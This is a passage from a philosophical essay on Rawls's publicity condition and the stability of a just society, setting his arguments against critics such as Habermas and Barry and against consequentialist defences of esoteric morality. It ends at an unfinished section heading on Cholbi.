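Rawls's example was Jeremy Bentham, an early utilitarian who, on some interpretations, believed that people pursue only their own interests. If that were true, nobody could come to want the greatest happiness for its own sake. A legislator could only arrange incentives so that selfish people produced it. Such a society might run well for a long time, but its members would never acquire a sense of justice. Rawls treated Bentham's position as an instructive extreme, but did not say that it was incoherent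 or that the society would be unjust.

Rawls gives stability different weights at different stages of the argument. In section 29, it is one of the grounds for choosing the two principles over the principle of utility. In Part Three, where he discusses it at length, the parties have already chosen their principles, and he is checking whether they need to reconsider.

The check relies on three psychological laws. Children come to love parents who evidently love them. People come to trust associates who evidently do their share. Once people see that just institutions benefit them and those they care about, they come to want to uphold those institutions. In each case, people return the good will they receive. Rawls thought that this would work less well in a utilitarian society, because he saw no reason why people who lose out when total advantages are maximised should feel friendly towards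 those who gain. John Stuart Mill had hoped that, as civilisation advanced, each person would come to want only benefits in which others shared. Rawls answered that this is a desire to follow something like his own rule about inequalities, not the principle of utility. He also conjectured that natural selection would favour a capacity for fair dealing over a capacity for universal benevolence.

But Rawls denied that his remarks about evolution were meant to justify his theory, and he did not claim that it was the most stable one. A conception, he wrote, "need only be stable enough", by which he meant not so unstable that the parties would prefer a different one. Even this minimum depends on a comparison with the alternatives. In *A Theory of Justice*, stability therefore serves mainly to rank conceptions and confirm a choice. Severe enough instability could make the parties reconsider, but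 there is no fixed level of stability below which principles stop being principles of justice.

Rawls's discussion of people who lack a sense of justice fits this interpretation. In section 86 he asked whether wanting to be just is good for the person who wants it. He imagined someone in a well-ordered society who is tempted to fake a sense of justice. Since everyone knows the principles, this man would have to profess them constantly without believing them, which would cause him some psychological strain. He could not choose whom he harmed, because cheating on his taxes would hurt his friends along with everyone else. He could not share fully in the life of his society. He would also fail to express his nature as a free and equal person, since people can do that only by putting justice ahead of their other aims.

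Rawls thought these reasons would be enough for most people, but he granted that they might not be enough for some, given their desires and temperaments. Everyone else may still make these people comply, and he said of them only that "their nature is their misfortune". If there were many such people, the society would be less stable and would have to rely more on punishment. He held that each person would still benefit from everyone else honouring the principles.

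The book gives the intrinsic reading less support on stability than on publicity. Rawls distinguished two sources of instability, the temptation to take advantage of other people's compliance and the fear that they will not comply. Thomas Hobbes had proposed to remove both with a sovereign whom everyone believes to be effective. Rawls remarked that mutual trust and a shared sense of justice bring about the same result. If the result is all that matters, a society could use whichever method is easier. In section 86, Rawls gave a reason to prefer the sense of justice, namely that it is good for the people who have it. But he did not go on to claim there that a society wrongs its citizens if it secures their obedience in some other way.

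Publicity and stability can also conflict, because people respond to the good will they think they see. A convincing lie could win as much loyalty as the truth. In section 69 Rawls rejected Plato's noble lie, along with rulers' promotion of a religion they do not believe in to preserve a society "that could not otherwise survive". Since the lie preserves the society in such a case, his objection cannot have been that it would fail to do so. He objected because a conception of justice must be justified by the conditions of human life as we know them, or not at all. An instrumentalist may suspect that a society built on such a lie would go wrong in some other way, but Rawls's objection did not depend on that.

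## Rawls's Kantian account and its critics, 1980 to 2011

In 1971 Rawls did not say directly why a theorist who sets up the original position should insist on public principles. He explained why in the Dewey Lectures, published as *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory* (1980), where he meant to set out the Kantian roots of his theory more clearly. He argued that institutions coerce people and shape their characters and ambitions, so free citizens must be in a position to know about this influence and accept it.

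### The three levels of publicity

Rawls divided publicity into three levels in the lectures. He kept the division in *Political Liberalism* (1993, expanded edition 2005) and in his last restatement of the theory, which appeared in 2001:

1. Citizens accept the same principles of justice, know that the others do, and know or reasonably believe that their institutions satisfy them.
2. Citizens share the general beliefs, about human nature and how institutions work, that support choosing those principles.
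3. Citizens can find the full justification of the principles in their public culture, including everything that a philosopher defending them would say.

The first level is roughly the publicity condition of 1971. A society that reaches all three levels meets Rawls's full publicity condition. The philosophical argument need only be available to citizens who want it, and Rawls did not expect many to study it. In 2001 he admitted to a fantasy in which books like his own belong to the public culture.

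A society fails at the second level if, for instance, its schools teach that every country that shared wealth more equally has starved. Its citizens may accept their principles openly and apply them honestly, but they might have wanted different principles if they had known more history.

A society can also meet the first level and fail the third. Imagine a republic that prints Rawls's two principles at the head of its constitution. All its citizens accept them, each knows that the others do, and auditors confirm every year that the courts, schools and taxes satisfy them. The textbooks are accurate about economics and psychology. But the founders sealed their reasons for choosing these principles in an archive, and the law forbids anyone to discuss why the country has them rather than others. Children learn the principles by rote, and citizens who are asked why inequalities must benefit the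 worst off can answer only that this is the custom.

The ban on discussion matters more than the archive. Rawls asked that a justification be available, and citizens who could argue freely might work one out without knowing what the founders thought.

Rawls limited the shared beliefs of the second level to common sense and undisputed science. Citizens disagree about religion and the good life, and he thought only coercion could end this disagreement. The parties in the original position must therefore agree on rules for weighing evidence as well as on principles. *Rawls on Freedom and Equality* (2013), a blog commentary on the lectures, points out that Rawls could keep a doctrine out of the public argument without deciding whether it is true.

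By 2001 he also hoped that full publicity would produce a society without ideology in Karl Marx's sense, meaning false beliefs that disguise how a society works or reconcile people to their place in it. He conceded that publicity could not guarantee this. But freedom of thought tends to expose such beliefs over time, and people whose institutions are just need them less.

### Coercion and the formation of character

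Rawls thought the full publicity condition suited political justice but might be less compelling for other parts of morality. Someone who dislikes a housing cooperative can move out, but people normally enter a political society by being born and leave it by dying. The state also backs its rules with force. In a democracy that force belongs to the citizens as a body, so each takes part in coercing the rest. Rawls held that the grounds for such coercion should stand up to public scrutiny.

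His argument from character goes further, because institutions influence people who never come near a courtroom. One can set it out in steps:

1. The constitution, the economy and the schools shape what citizens want and how they think of themselves.
2. When a citizen accepts these institutions, her acceptance is therefore partly their product.
3. Free persons regard themselves as able to examine and revise their aims, whatever their upbringing.
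4. They can examine the influence of their institutions only if they can find out which principles the institutions follow and what justifies those principles.
5. A society of free persons must therefore make these things available to them.

The citizens of the sealed republic accept just principles, but they would probably have accepted a caste system as firmly if the founders had chosen one, and they have no way to tell the difference. Rawls's argument concerns what they are in a position to do, and it applies even to a citizen who would never have looked in the archive. It is not a prediction that opening the archive and lifting the ban would make them happier or more loyal. This makes it a better basis for the intrinsic reading than anything Rawls had offered in 1971.

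Rawls still mentioned publicity's effects as well. He thought that when citizens can explain why they believe in their institutions, their explanations strengthen those institutions. In 2001 he also gave publicity an educational role, since people who grow up in a well-ordered society learn from its public culture to see themselves as free and equal.

The educational role raises a difficulty for the argument from character. If people learn from a public conception of justice to think of themselves as free, then publicity helps create the demand it satisfies. An instrumentalist could say that people raised to want less knowledge would have no complaint about lacking it. Rawls could reply that they still have the capacity to form and revise their aims, even if nobody has taught them to value it. That reply was easy to make in 1980, when he rested his theory on a Kantian view of persons, but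 it became harder once he presented the idea of free and equal citizens as drawn from the culture of modern democracies, which the sealed republic may not share.

It is also doubtful how much of the argument comes from Kant. According to *Rawls on Freedom and Equality*, Kant's account of publicity has no essential connection with the idea of autonomy in his moral philosophy. The argument from character depends on this connection, so Rawls seems to have combined two ideas that Kant kept separate.

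### Autonomy and friendship under test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds three arguments for publicity in Rawls's writings. The one from stability is purely instrumental, because it would give no reason for publicity if people supported hidden principles just as readily.

The arguments from political autonomy and civic friendship pass the fixed-results test, because citizens of the secretive society cannot endorse terms they don't know or knowingly uphold them together. It is less clear that either argument still holds when a government can trade some people's autonomy or friendship for other people's.

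Suppose a ministry could make the next three generations much better at understanding and judging their institutions by deceiving the present generation about the reasons for a school reform. If political autonomy is a good that the state should promote, the ministry should deceive them. The argument from autonomy to publicity usually starts from each citizen's "weighty interest" in autonomy, and officials can add up and compare interests. This is also the form of the argument that critics such as Joseph Raz and Steven Wall attack.

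The philosopher Charles Larmore offered a different basis in *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism* (1999), where he asked why the terms of political life should be open to reasonable agreement at all. He appealed to respect for persons, who can think and act for reasons. A state that obtains obedience by threats alone uses them as means, whereas one that rests its coercion on principles they can accept also engages their reason. Larmore rejected the answer that people are in general bound only by moral rules they could not reasonably reject, because he considered that view of morality itself too controversial.

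Respect of this kind governs how the state may treat each person, so the ministry cannot make up for deceiving one generation by respecting three others. The autonomy argument supports the intrinsic reading if it rests on such respect. Otherwise, it describes a benefit that a well-meaning government might redistribute.

Larmore's basis also has the advantage of not relying on the ideal of critical reflection on one's whole way of life, which classical liberals such as Kant and John Stuart Mill used to defend their politics. Many people value belonging and tradition more highly, and Larmore counted them as reasonable too. The case for publicity is part of the full justification that citizens must be able to accept at the third level. If it relied on the classical ideal, these citizens could not accept it, and the publicity condition would not meet its own requirement. Rawls avoided this problem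 after 1980 by distinguishing political autonomy, which concerns people's standing as citizens, from autonomy as an ideal for life in general.

Respect may require less than Larmore thought. A ruler who openly imposes principles his subjects reject, and explains his reasons, has engaged their reason to some extent. If that is enough for respect, he must tell them his principles but need not find principles they can accept. The intrinsic reading would then hold for disclosure, but not for the whole of Rawls's first level, which also requires citizens to accept the principles.

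Larmore's later essay *Public Reason* (2003) suggests why citizens must know that the others know. Larmore argued that Rawls had always wanted more than public knowledge. Rawls also wanted citizens to accept principles for reasons that count for them because they can affirm those reasons together, and Larmore thought he used the language of a contract to express this. Suppose one member of the cooperative accepts the points scale partly because her neighbours can accept it too. She then needs to know that they do, and she could not learn this from a private letter from the committee.

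Rawls developed this demand for shared reasons into his doctrine of public reason. When citizens justify political power over fundamental questions, they should appeal to reasons that all free and equal citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse. A Christian who opposes abortion on religious grounds may live by her religion, but she needs other reasons to support a legal ban. Critics object that, to persuade others, she may then offer an argument she doesn't believe. The doctrine would give her a motive to hide her real reasons, although Rawls designed it to keep the grounds of coercion in the open. In his late work, Rawls reduced this problem by allowing citizens to state their religious reasons publicly, provided that they or others supply suitable public reasons in due course.

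Respect for persons also seems to reach beyond fellow citizens, since states coerce foreigners at their borders. O'Neill (2003), in *Constructivism in Rawls and Kant*, contrasts Kant's public, the whole world, with Rawls's, the citizens of one bounded democratic society. Larmore admitted that respect cannot explain why some people regard themselves as a single people, and thought that shared history has to explain it.

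In the friendship argument, by contrast, openness is part of civic friendship rather than a way of producing it, because nobody can knowingly share in maintaining just institutions while ignorant of what makes them just. But civic friendship is still a good, and the argument doesn't rule out sacrificing it in one province to secure it in ten, as the government could in the case of the eleven provinces. A citizen who doesn't care for civic friendship might also wonder why the state should owe it to her.

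Critics add that openness about shared principles may not be the only way to achieve civic friendship. Paul Billingham, Simon Caney and Brian Kogelmann argue that democracies without public reason could achieve it equally well. Their objection concerns restraint in political argument more than secrecy. It would be harder to show that citizens can be friends in the relevant sense when some of them hide the principles of their common life from the rest.

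### Stability for the right reasons

Rawls revised his account of stability because he came to think that the well-ordered society he had described in 1971 could not exist. He had pictured its members agreeing on principles of justice and on the wider moral outlook behind them. But people who are free to think and speak will reach different conclusions about religion and morality without being unreasonable. In *Political Liberalism* he called this the fact of reasonable pluralism. A state would have to use oppression to keep everyone loyal to one outlook, even a liberal one.

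Rawls replaced the shared outlook with an *overlapping consensus*. Citizens hold different "comprehensive doctrines", such as Catholicism or utilitarianism, and each supports the same political principles from within her own doctrine. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps because it cannot win. His example of such a truce was religious toleration in the sixteenth century, when Catholics and Protestants both thought that a ruler should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy. Either side would have abandoned toleration once it became strong enough.

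An overlapping consensus should survive when one group grows, and that is a good result, so the example cannot show whether Rawls objected to truces only because they are fragile. To test the intrinsic reading, we have to imagine a truce whose balance of power never shifts. Rawls answered such a case in his 2001 restatement, where he distinguished two ways of being concerned with stability. On the practical view, a philosopher first works out a sound conception of justice and then looks for means to make people comply, by persuasion if possible and by penalties if necessary. Rawls rejected this view. He cared about the kind of stability, including the forces that produce it, and he wanted citizens to support just institutions out of informed allegiance.

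Rawls concluded, as he had in *Political Liberalism*, that his own conception of justice is "not reasonable in the first place" unless it can win support by addressing each citizen's reason. Otherwise it would explain only how the people in power can satisfy themselves that they are acting properly, not why their power is legitimate. Under his liberal principle of legitimacy, political power is fully proper only when its holders follow a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, may reasonably be expected to endorse.

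In 1971 Rawls did not claim that a society wrongs its citizens if it secures their obedience by other means. His later argument comes close to that claim, but it treats the fault as a lack of legitimacy. A government that maintained just institutions with an unbeatable police force might distribute liberties and incomes exactly as justice requires and still lack the right to impose them.

The same restatement contains a more down-to-earth account of what holds a society together. Rawls compared his principle that inequalities must benefit the least advantaged with a rival that guarantees equal liberties and a social minimum and then maximises average utility. To illustrate with invented numbers, a society might have two groups of equal size, each with 40 under strict equality. Allowing some inequality raises the better-off to 70 and the worse-off to 50. Beyond that point the better-off can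 gain only at the others' expense, reaching 100 while the worse-off fall to 45. Under Rawls's principle, the groups would have 70 and 50. If these numbers also measure utility, they would have 100 and 45 under the rival, because the average rises from 60 to 72.5.

The better-off would gain 30 by reopening the agreement, and since they hold most positions of authority they are well placed to try. Rawls gave three reasons why they would not usually want to:

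- They have learned from the public culture to see society as cooperation among equals, and so expect its terms to be reciprocal.
- They know that they already benefit from talents and starting points they did nothing to deserve.
- They value the trust that grows when nobody uses a change in bargaining power to extract better terms.

Each of these reasons depends on publicity. The worse-off, for example, can take the others' restraint as a sign of good faith only if everyone knows the principle. Rawls treats publicity here as a cause of stability, and whether it works as he hoped is an empirical question that he did not try to settle with evidence. The account shows that he never gave up the instrumental case, since his last statement of the theory includes it alongside the claim about legitimacy.

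### Habermas's objection and Rawls's reply

In March 1995 the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and Rawls discussed each other's work in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Habermas asked whether the overlapping consensus helps to show that Rawls's theory is right, or shows only that a society already committed to the theory would be stable. In the second case, he argued, the consensus shows that people *accept* the theory, which is useful for social peace, but not that the theory is *acceptable*, meaning that it deserves their assent.

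Habermas granted that Rawls could not be interpreted purely instrumentally, as caring only about peace, because citizens have to find the principles convincing before any consensus can form. But he thought Rawls had not justified the stronger interpretation. Rawls worked out the principles first and then considered whether people with different doctrines could support them. A philosopher who does this is forecasting other people's agreement, and Habermas thought that only actual citizens, arguing with one another in public, could test the principles.

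Rawls replied by distinguishing three kinds of justification, which the cooperative's cleaning rota can illustrate. The committee first defends the rota as fair to its members, leaving their other beliefs aside. Rawls called this *pro tanto* justification, meaning that it gives a reason to accept the rota, but one that other values might outweigh. Each member then checks for herself whether she can accept the rota given everything else she believes. A member who keeps the Sabbath may find that she can, as long as she can swap her Saturdays. Rawls called this *full* justification. Finally, the members learn that all of them have found the rota acceptable in this way, though they need not know or share one another's reasons. Rawls called this *public* justification.

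On this account the consensus helps justify the rota. The first argument is provisional, and the committee would have to reconsider if many reasonable members found that the rota violated their deepest commitments. When they all endorse it, each also learns that she is not imposing it on anyone who has reasonable grounds to reject it. A person who respects her neighbours cares about knowing this, however long the rota lasts. Rawls said that stability for the right reasons depends on public justification of this kind.

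The reply answers the charge that the consensus has only a stabilising function. It is less successful against the complaint about forecasts, because Rawls counted only reasonable citizens. He defined them as people who offer others fair terms of cooperation and accept that sincere, careful thinkers will go on disagreeing. The more closely this definition resembles a commitment to liberal principles, the less we learn when reasonable people endorse them. If Rawls loosened the definition to include more actual citizens, he would learn more from their support. But their support would then depend on facts about current opinion, and Habermas's distinction between acceptance and acceptability would apply again.

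Yalcin (2015), in *A defence of public reason*, chooses the first alternative and reads Rawls's question about stability as a normative one within ideal theory, not as one about how actual people stay loyal to their institutions. This defends Rawls against Habermas's criticism, but it separates stability for the right reasons from anything an observer could measure. Two societies with the same level of popular support might differ in whether they have it.

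Rawls's exclusion of unreasonable people also affects what he could say to a benevolent autocrat. In the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism* he considered rulers who claim that democracy denies values that only autocratic rule can secure. He answered that their doctrine is politically unreasonable, and that within political liberalism nothing more need be said. The answer is consistent, but it will not persuade a ruler who doubts that he owes his subjects terms they could accept. Larmore thought that Rawls and Habermas both wanted political principles independent of deeper doctrines, and that both missed the moral commitment that makes such principles worth seeking, which is respect for persons. In his view, this respect explains why we should look for agreement, so its authority cannot depend on agreement.

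### Barry, Freeman and Weithman

In 1971 Rawls had tried to show that being just is good for the just person. The British political philosopher Brian Barry argued in *John Rawls and the Search for Stability*, also published in 1995, that this was unnecessary. In Barry's view, people can do what is just because they believe it is just, and a theory of justice needs to show only that enough of them would have this motive. He therefore saw no reason to rebuild the theory around an overlapping consensus if Rawls's attempt fails because citizens disagree about what is good.

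Barry's citizens uphold just institutions from a sense of justice, which would count as a right reason on almost any account, so his position is not instrumentalist. He denied only that they also need a reason based on their own good. On this view, stability requires only that people can be brought to care about justice, which is a fairly modest requirement.

Samuel Freeman, a former student of Rawls, defended the more ambitious project in *Congruence and the Good of Justice* (2003). He divided Rawls's argument for stability into two parts. The first is that people raised under just institutions would acquire a sense of justice. The second is that it would be rational for them to keep it, given everything else they want, which Freeman called "congruence" between the right and the good. Rawls's Kantian case for congruence was that people express their nature as free and equal by putting justice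 first. On Freeman's interpretation, pluralism undermines this argument because many reasonable citizens do not regard expressing their nature this way as their highest good; a devout believer, for example, may put obedience to God first.

Freeman's second part connects stability with the argument for publicity. Institutions give people their sense of justice, along with many of their other desires. If citizens read the full justification and concluded that their sense of justice regularly costs them what matters most in their lives, they might still act justly, as Barry rightly says. But they would have reason to wish that their schools had brought them up differently, and on reflection they could hardly accept that influence. If free persons must be able to accept what has shaped them, congruence matters even in a society that would last without it.

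Paul Weithman gave another defence in *Why Political Liberalism?* (2011). He distinguished *inherent* stability, which arises from motives people acquire by living under just institutions, from *imposed* stability, which depends on something like Hobbes's sovereign. Weithman thought Rawls was trying to solve a problem of collective action. A citizen may want to be just and still worry that others will find justice too demanding and start to cheat. If she expects them to, she has a reason to protect herself by cheating first, and they can reason about her in the same way. Barry's motive doesn't remove this worry, because someone who wants to be just may also want not to be exploited. Rawls therefore had to show that each citizen has sufficient reason, from her own point of view, to remain just when the others are just, and that everyone can know this. Citizens who know this about one another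 don't need a sovereign to enforce their terms.

This explains why mutual knowledge contributes to stability, but a sovereign could also remove the fear of being cheated. Weithman therefore needs a reason to prefer inherent stability to imposed stability when both would last equally well. He found one in Rawls's hope of showing that human beings are capable of living justly together. A society that stays just only because a sovereign compels it does not support that hope. This is plainly not an argument about results, but it will not persuade someone who is content with just results and indifferent to what they reveal about human nature.

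George Klosko replied to Weithman in *Stability, Political and Conception*. Weithman had convinced him that Rawls was deeply concerned with these matters, but Klosko expected most readers to find Rawls's position extreme and improbable. He also doubted that the distinction between inherent and imposed stability could support the argument Weithman built on it. Rawls's own treatment of punishment gives some support to this doubt. Rawls accepted in 1971 that even a well-ordered society may need penalties, because they assure people who want to comply that others will comply too. A small fine in the cooperative might keep the rota going mainly by reassuring members who would gladly clean the stairs anyway. Their sense of fairness and the fine would then both help to sustain the rota, and societies could combine the two in any proportion. A society that reassures its members still differs from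 one that merely frightens them, but if the difference is one of degree, it is hard to say how much enforcement a conception of justice can need before it stops being reasonable.

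## Consequentialist replies to the publicity condition, 1978 to today

Sidgwick admitted that utilitarians might do best to hide their doctrine from most people. Critics later made this an objection. Most philosophers who replied accepted that their theory can recommend secrecy but denied that this counts against it. They usually defended consequentialism in general, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its results are. Utilitarianism is the version that counts only well-being as good.

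### Government House and manipulation

The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave the objection its best-known name, "Government House utilitarianism," after the residence of a British colonial governor. He used the phrase for an arrangement in which a small elite knows the utilitarian purpose of the rules while everyone else believes in the rules themselves. He thought this arrangement was paternalistic and elitist.

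His charge contains two complaints. The first is that such rulers will govern badly. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2013), in *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, the Polish version of their 2010 defence of secrecy, describe colonial officials who discuss policy with one another and with the imperial government but never with the people it affects, and who soon persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best for everyone. A consequentialist can fully accept the first complaint because it is about results. The second is that such rulers manage their subjects without having to answer to them. This is true of even a wise and disinterested governor, so the complaint would stand even if secrecy had no bad effects.

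Adrian Piper argued in *Utility, Publicity, and Manipulation* (1978) that any workable utilitarian doctrine requires secrecy, and she objected that this makes the doctrine manipulative. A utilitarian official decides what citizens should believe by considering the consequences, just as she decides where to build a bridge. She cares whether citizens have good reasons for a belief only if that changes the consequences.

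Consequentialists can reply that deception, manipulation and paternalism are usually wrong but not always, and that deceiving people about morality is no worse in itself than deceiving them about anything else. Cholbi (2020) sets out this reply in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* before giving his own objection to secrecy. The reply is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that manipulation wrongs a person whatever its results. Consequentialists therefore also tried to show that their critics had no independent argument for publicity.

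### What is true and what to believe

Williams once offered what looked like such an argument. On this argument, people should not believe utilitarianism whether or not it is true. If it is true, then on fairly plausible assumptions it is better that they do not believe it, and if it is false, it is certainly better that they do not.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), distinguished the theory that people morally ought to try to believe from the theory that is true or best justified. Eggleston uses this distinction to answer Williams. If utilitarianism is true, disbelief is better in the practical sense that people will be happier, whereas if it is false, disbelief is better in that they will avoid an error. Neither sense of "better" supports Williams's conclusion in both cases. Eggleston illustrates the difference with a character in David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural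 Religion*, who argues for God from the order in nature and for belief in an afterlife from its usefulness to morals. Someone could accept that the belief is useful and still doubt the afterlife exists.

A theory is *self-effacing* if, in some circumstances, it implies that everyone should believe some other theory. Parfit expected consequentialism to be only partly self-effacing, because some people would go on believing it, though they might have to keep quiet about it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer agree, and doubt that the world would be better without any consequentialists, since Bentham, Mill and other utilitarian reformers improved the world.

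Parfit's distinction establishes that a theory can be true even if people ought not to believe it. Rawls was concerned with whether officials may coerce people on the basis of a theory they conceal, and the distinction does not settle that question. The members may still object to the housing committee keeping its points scale secret, even if the scale is exactly the right one.

### The charge of begging the question

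Peter Railton (1984) and David Brink (1989) argued that the publicity condition begs the question against consequentialism. Consequentialists judge every act by its results, including the act of teaching a moral theory. Someone who rejects a theory because it recommends its own concealment exempts teaching from this standard without giving consequentialists a reason to accept the exemption.

Eggleston explains why the publicity condition has to be about acts. Nobody can decide to believe that the earth is flat. So a theory that requires people not to believe it must require acts that lead to disbelief, such as changing what schools teach. Banning such theories restricts the acts that a moral theory may prescribe, and the parties to the dispute already disagree about which acts are right.

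Rawls had defended publicity only on the ground that it is reasonable, and Samuel Scheffler pointed out that consequentialists can reply that it does not seem reasonable to them. Scheffler made this point against the critics of consequentialism, although he had a "persistent feeling of discomfort" about theories that require widespread ignorance of their principles.

The charge succeeds against anyone who presents publicity as a neutral test that a theory must pass before its merits are discussed. It has less force against the intrinsic reading, which is openly a moral claim. Brink himself concluded that publicity is a substantive moral commitment that is plausible but open to revision. Eggleston allows that such a claim can count against a theory if it is part of a rival theory, or at least a sketch of one. Rawls had a rival theory, and by 1980 he was also arguing for publicity on the grounds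 that the state has the power to coerce citizens and shape their characters. Eggleston dismisses Rawls's later remarks on reasonableness in a footnote and does not discuss this argument.

The consequentialist's critics deny that we should judge acts of teaching only by their results, so he too begs the question if he rejects publicity on that premise alone.

### Eggleston's three versions

Eggleston begins with a familiar problem for act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its effect on happiness. People who always tried to maximise happiness would waste time calculating, bend their calculations in their own favour, and miss the benefits of friendship and kept promises. If they would be happier believing something else, act utilitarianism directs them to believe it. Eggleston asks whether that makes the theory unacceptable, and distinguishes three conditions that might exclude it:

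- **The ban on self-effacing theories** excludes a theory if circumstances could arise in which it requires everyone it applies to not to believe it.
- **The ban on esoteric theories** excludes a theory if circumstances could arise in which it requires even one such person not to believe it.
- **Rawls's publicity condition** also requires that everyone be able to acknowledge the theory publicly to everyone else.

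The housing committee's principle would violate all three requirements if it implied that everyone, including the committee, should forget it. If only the ordinary members had to remain ignorant of it, it would violate the ban on esoteric theories but not the ban on self-effacing ones. If everyone could believe it as long as each thought she was the only one who did, it would violate only Rawls's condition.

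Every theory that the weakest ban excludes is also excluded by the others. Eggleston therefore attacks the ban on self-effacing theories, since the stricter conditions must be unreasonable if even this one excludes too much. His argument runs as follows:

1. Many moral theories require people to prevent a disaster when they can do so without great cost to themselves. A disaster here is an outcome much worse than every alternative. Common-sense morality includes such a duty.
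2. Suppose someone has only two options. One leads to a disaster, while the other prevents it but causes everyone to stop believing the theory.
3. The theory requires her to prevent the disaster.
4. It therefore requires an act after which nobody believes it, and so violates the ban.

For instance, a doctor might be able to stop a plague only with a drug that wipes out everyone's belief in common-sense morality. Common-sense morality would require him to use it.

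Eggleston constructs a similar case for Kant's theory, which does not judge acts by their results. Suppose a woman must either lie or do something that will cause all rational beings to stop believing Kant's theory. The theory forbids the lie, so it requires the act that destroys belief in it. Eggleston admits that such situations are unlikely, but his argument requires only that they be possible. To satisfy the ban, a theory must put preserving belief in itself above every other duty, including the duty not to kill innocent people. He concludes that the condition rules out many reasonable theories and allows only unreasonable ones.

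A Kantian might answer that principles must be justifiable to each person face to face, and that nobody can justify a deception about morality to the person she deceives. Eggleston replies that some Kantians relax their demands when circumstances are bad enough. He concedes that a strict Kantian may accept the disasters that follow from sticking to principle. He is writing for people who find publicity attractive because they have not noticed that it can lead to such disasters.

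### Whole moralities and political institutions

Eggleston's examples concern whole moral theories, whereas Rawls was choosing principles for a society's main institutions. Rawls's parties choose in light of the general facts of human psychology and society, which do not include drugs that erase moral belief. Eggleston grants that his argument does not refute a publicity condition formulated for the actual world, one that theories might satisfy to different degrees. Rawls's condition is much closer to this than to a demand about every conceivable situation.

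In the Kantian example, moreover, nobody rules by hidden principles. Belief in the theory disappears as a side effect of one woman's honesty.

A political case can avoid both differences. In it, a government can end a famine only by accepting food from a foreign power, which insists on new schoolbooks that omit the principles behind the country's constitution. The next generation will never have heard of the principles its courts apply. Rawls's theory might well imply that the government should accept the food as the lesser injustice, and that the state still owes these children something they lack. Eggleston's argument refutes the view that nobody may ever violate the publicity condition, but it doesn't show how much weight publicity has.

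It does mean that Rawls's followers cannot reject utilitarianism merely because it would recommend secrecy in some imaginable emergency, since their own theory would too. They have to argue that utilitarianism recommends secrecy too readily, or leaves out what secrecy does to the people kept in ignorance.

Cholbi answers Eggleston differently. He imagines a council whose members all believe a theory and openly decide that, in an emergency, some of them should stop using it to make decisions. He compares this to a constitution that lets a president suspend some of its provisions in a crisis. His answer works if people set the theory aside but still believe it. The comparison doesn't cover Eggleston's cases, in which people stop believing the theory, because suspending a constitution doesn't make everyone forget it.

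### A case for each kind of secrecy

De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend all four of Sidgwick's claims about secrecy, and give an example of each:

1. **Private advice.** Suppose that asking well-off people to give a tenth of their income to the very poor raises more money than asking for everything they can spare. A consequentialist should then ask publicly for a tenth, give more herself, and privately advise a friend who could live up to the higher standard to do the same.
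2. **Separate teaching.** An officer trains a few carefully chosen people to break terrorists psychologically, and orders everyone else to treat prisoners humanely, because he cannot trust the others to use such methods only when necessary.
3. **Relative secrecy.** A general saves a deserter with two small children from a mandatory life sentence, and has the records destroyed. The army would fight less well if soldiers knew that fathers could desert unpunished.
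4. **Perfect secrecy.** A surgeon kills a patient during a risky brain operation and uses his organs to save four others.

They accept that the surgeon acts rightly if nobody will ever find out and he will never be tempted to kill in a riskier case. But no real surgeon could be sure of this, so they think it is probably better to tell doctors, even in private, never to consider such a killing.

The philosopher Bernard Gert defined morality as a public system understood by everyone it applies to. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that Sidgwick was asking what an individual ought to do, which a definition cannot settle. They keep the requirement that anyone in the same circumstances may act in the same way, but count secrecy among the circumstances. Against T. M. Scanlon, who bases right and wrong on what we can justify to others, they point out that they are trying to justify secrecy to the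 readers of their paper. They acknowledge that the general's position is different, because he cannot explain himself to his soldiers without causing the harm he wants to avoid.

The general's case is the most relevant to Rawls, because the general controls a punishment that the state imposes. Suppose another father deserts in full view of his company and goes to prison for life. His children believe the law treats all deserters alike, but the general has made that false. They would have grounds to object if they knew, even though his secrecy does them no harm they will ever notice.

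De Lazari-Radek and Singer still want consequentialists to be open in most circumstances. Societies need trust and a shared code, rulers who cannot discuss their plans with the people affected make mistakes, and elites easily justify their own privileges. Children have to learn morality in public, and people who don't know the real reasons for their rules get little practice thinking critically about them. These reasons all support the instrumental reading.

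In the English version of the paper, de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that accepting esoteric morality has a further advantage, because it helps explain why people should accept consequentialism even while disapproving of some of its implications. It is useful for the public to condemn secret exceptions, and philosophers who read the paper belong to the public, so their resistance is good. This would explain the resistance even if secrecy were not wrong in itself.

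### Hooker's shared code

Brad Hooker rejects esoteric morality. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), he defends rule-consequentialism, which judges acts by the moral code that would have the best results if people generally accepted it. He imagines a million people who can understand only very simple rules, and one genius who could do more good by following complicated ones. Hooker says the genius must follow the simple rules too, unless doing so would lead to disaster.

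De Lazari-Radek and Singer use this exception against him. Suppose the country can resist an invasion only if its soldiers never leave their posts without orders, because most of them cannot judge when a fight is hopeless. The genius correctly judges that his platoon's position is lost, and escapes. A television reporter asks why he left. If he explains his reasoning, other soldiers will start to trust their own judgement and the country's defence will collapse, so he has to lie to prevent disaster. Hooker must therefore allow some secrecy, and since he counts even one person's death as a possible disaster, de Lazari-Radek and Singer think he would allow it nearly as often as they would.

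In *Publicity in morality*, Hooker (2010) replied that moral rules must be suitable for public acknowledgement, for teaching, for guiding behaviour and for justifying it to others. He stressed how far the usual form of act-consequentialism departs from this. It judges blame and punishment by their results too, so on this view a woman could do the best act available to her and others could still be right to punish her for it.

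People who follow the public rules raise the opposite problem. De Lazari-Radek and Singer discuss a man who was taught never to lie and refuses to do so even to save an innocent person. They are unsure whether to judge him by the rules he was taught, and remark that praise and blame are themselves acts with consequences. If nobody should be blamed for following the best public rules, a rule-consequentialist can ask why those rules should not settle what is wrong.

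Hooker does not derive publicity from its effects, since he requires the genius to follow the simple rules even when this does less good. He admits that the idea that morality is a shared code is not particularly consequentialist, and defends it because it fits convictions people keep after careful reflection. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that the public's convictions reflect prejudice and false religious beliefs, and that they themselves, after reflection, favour the best results. Hooker is therefore closer to the intrinsic reading than they are, although his reason concerns what morality is like rather than what a state owes its citizens.

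### Cholbi on burdens

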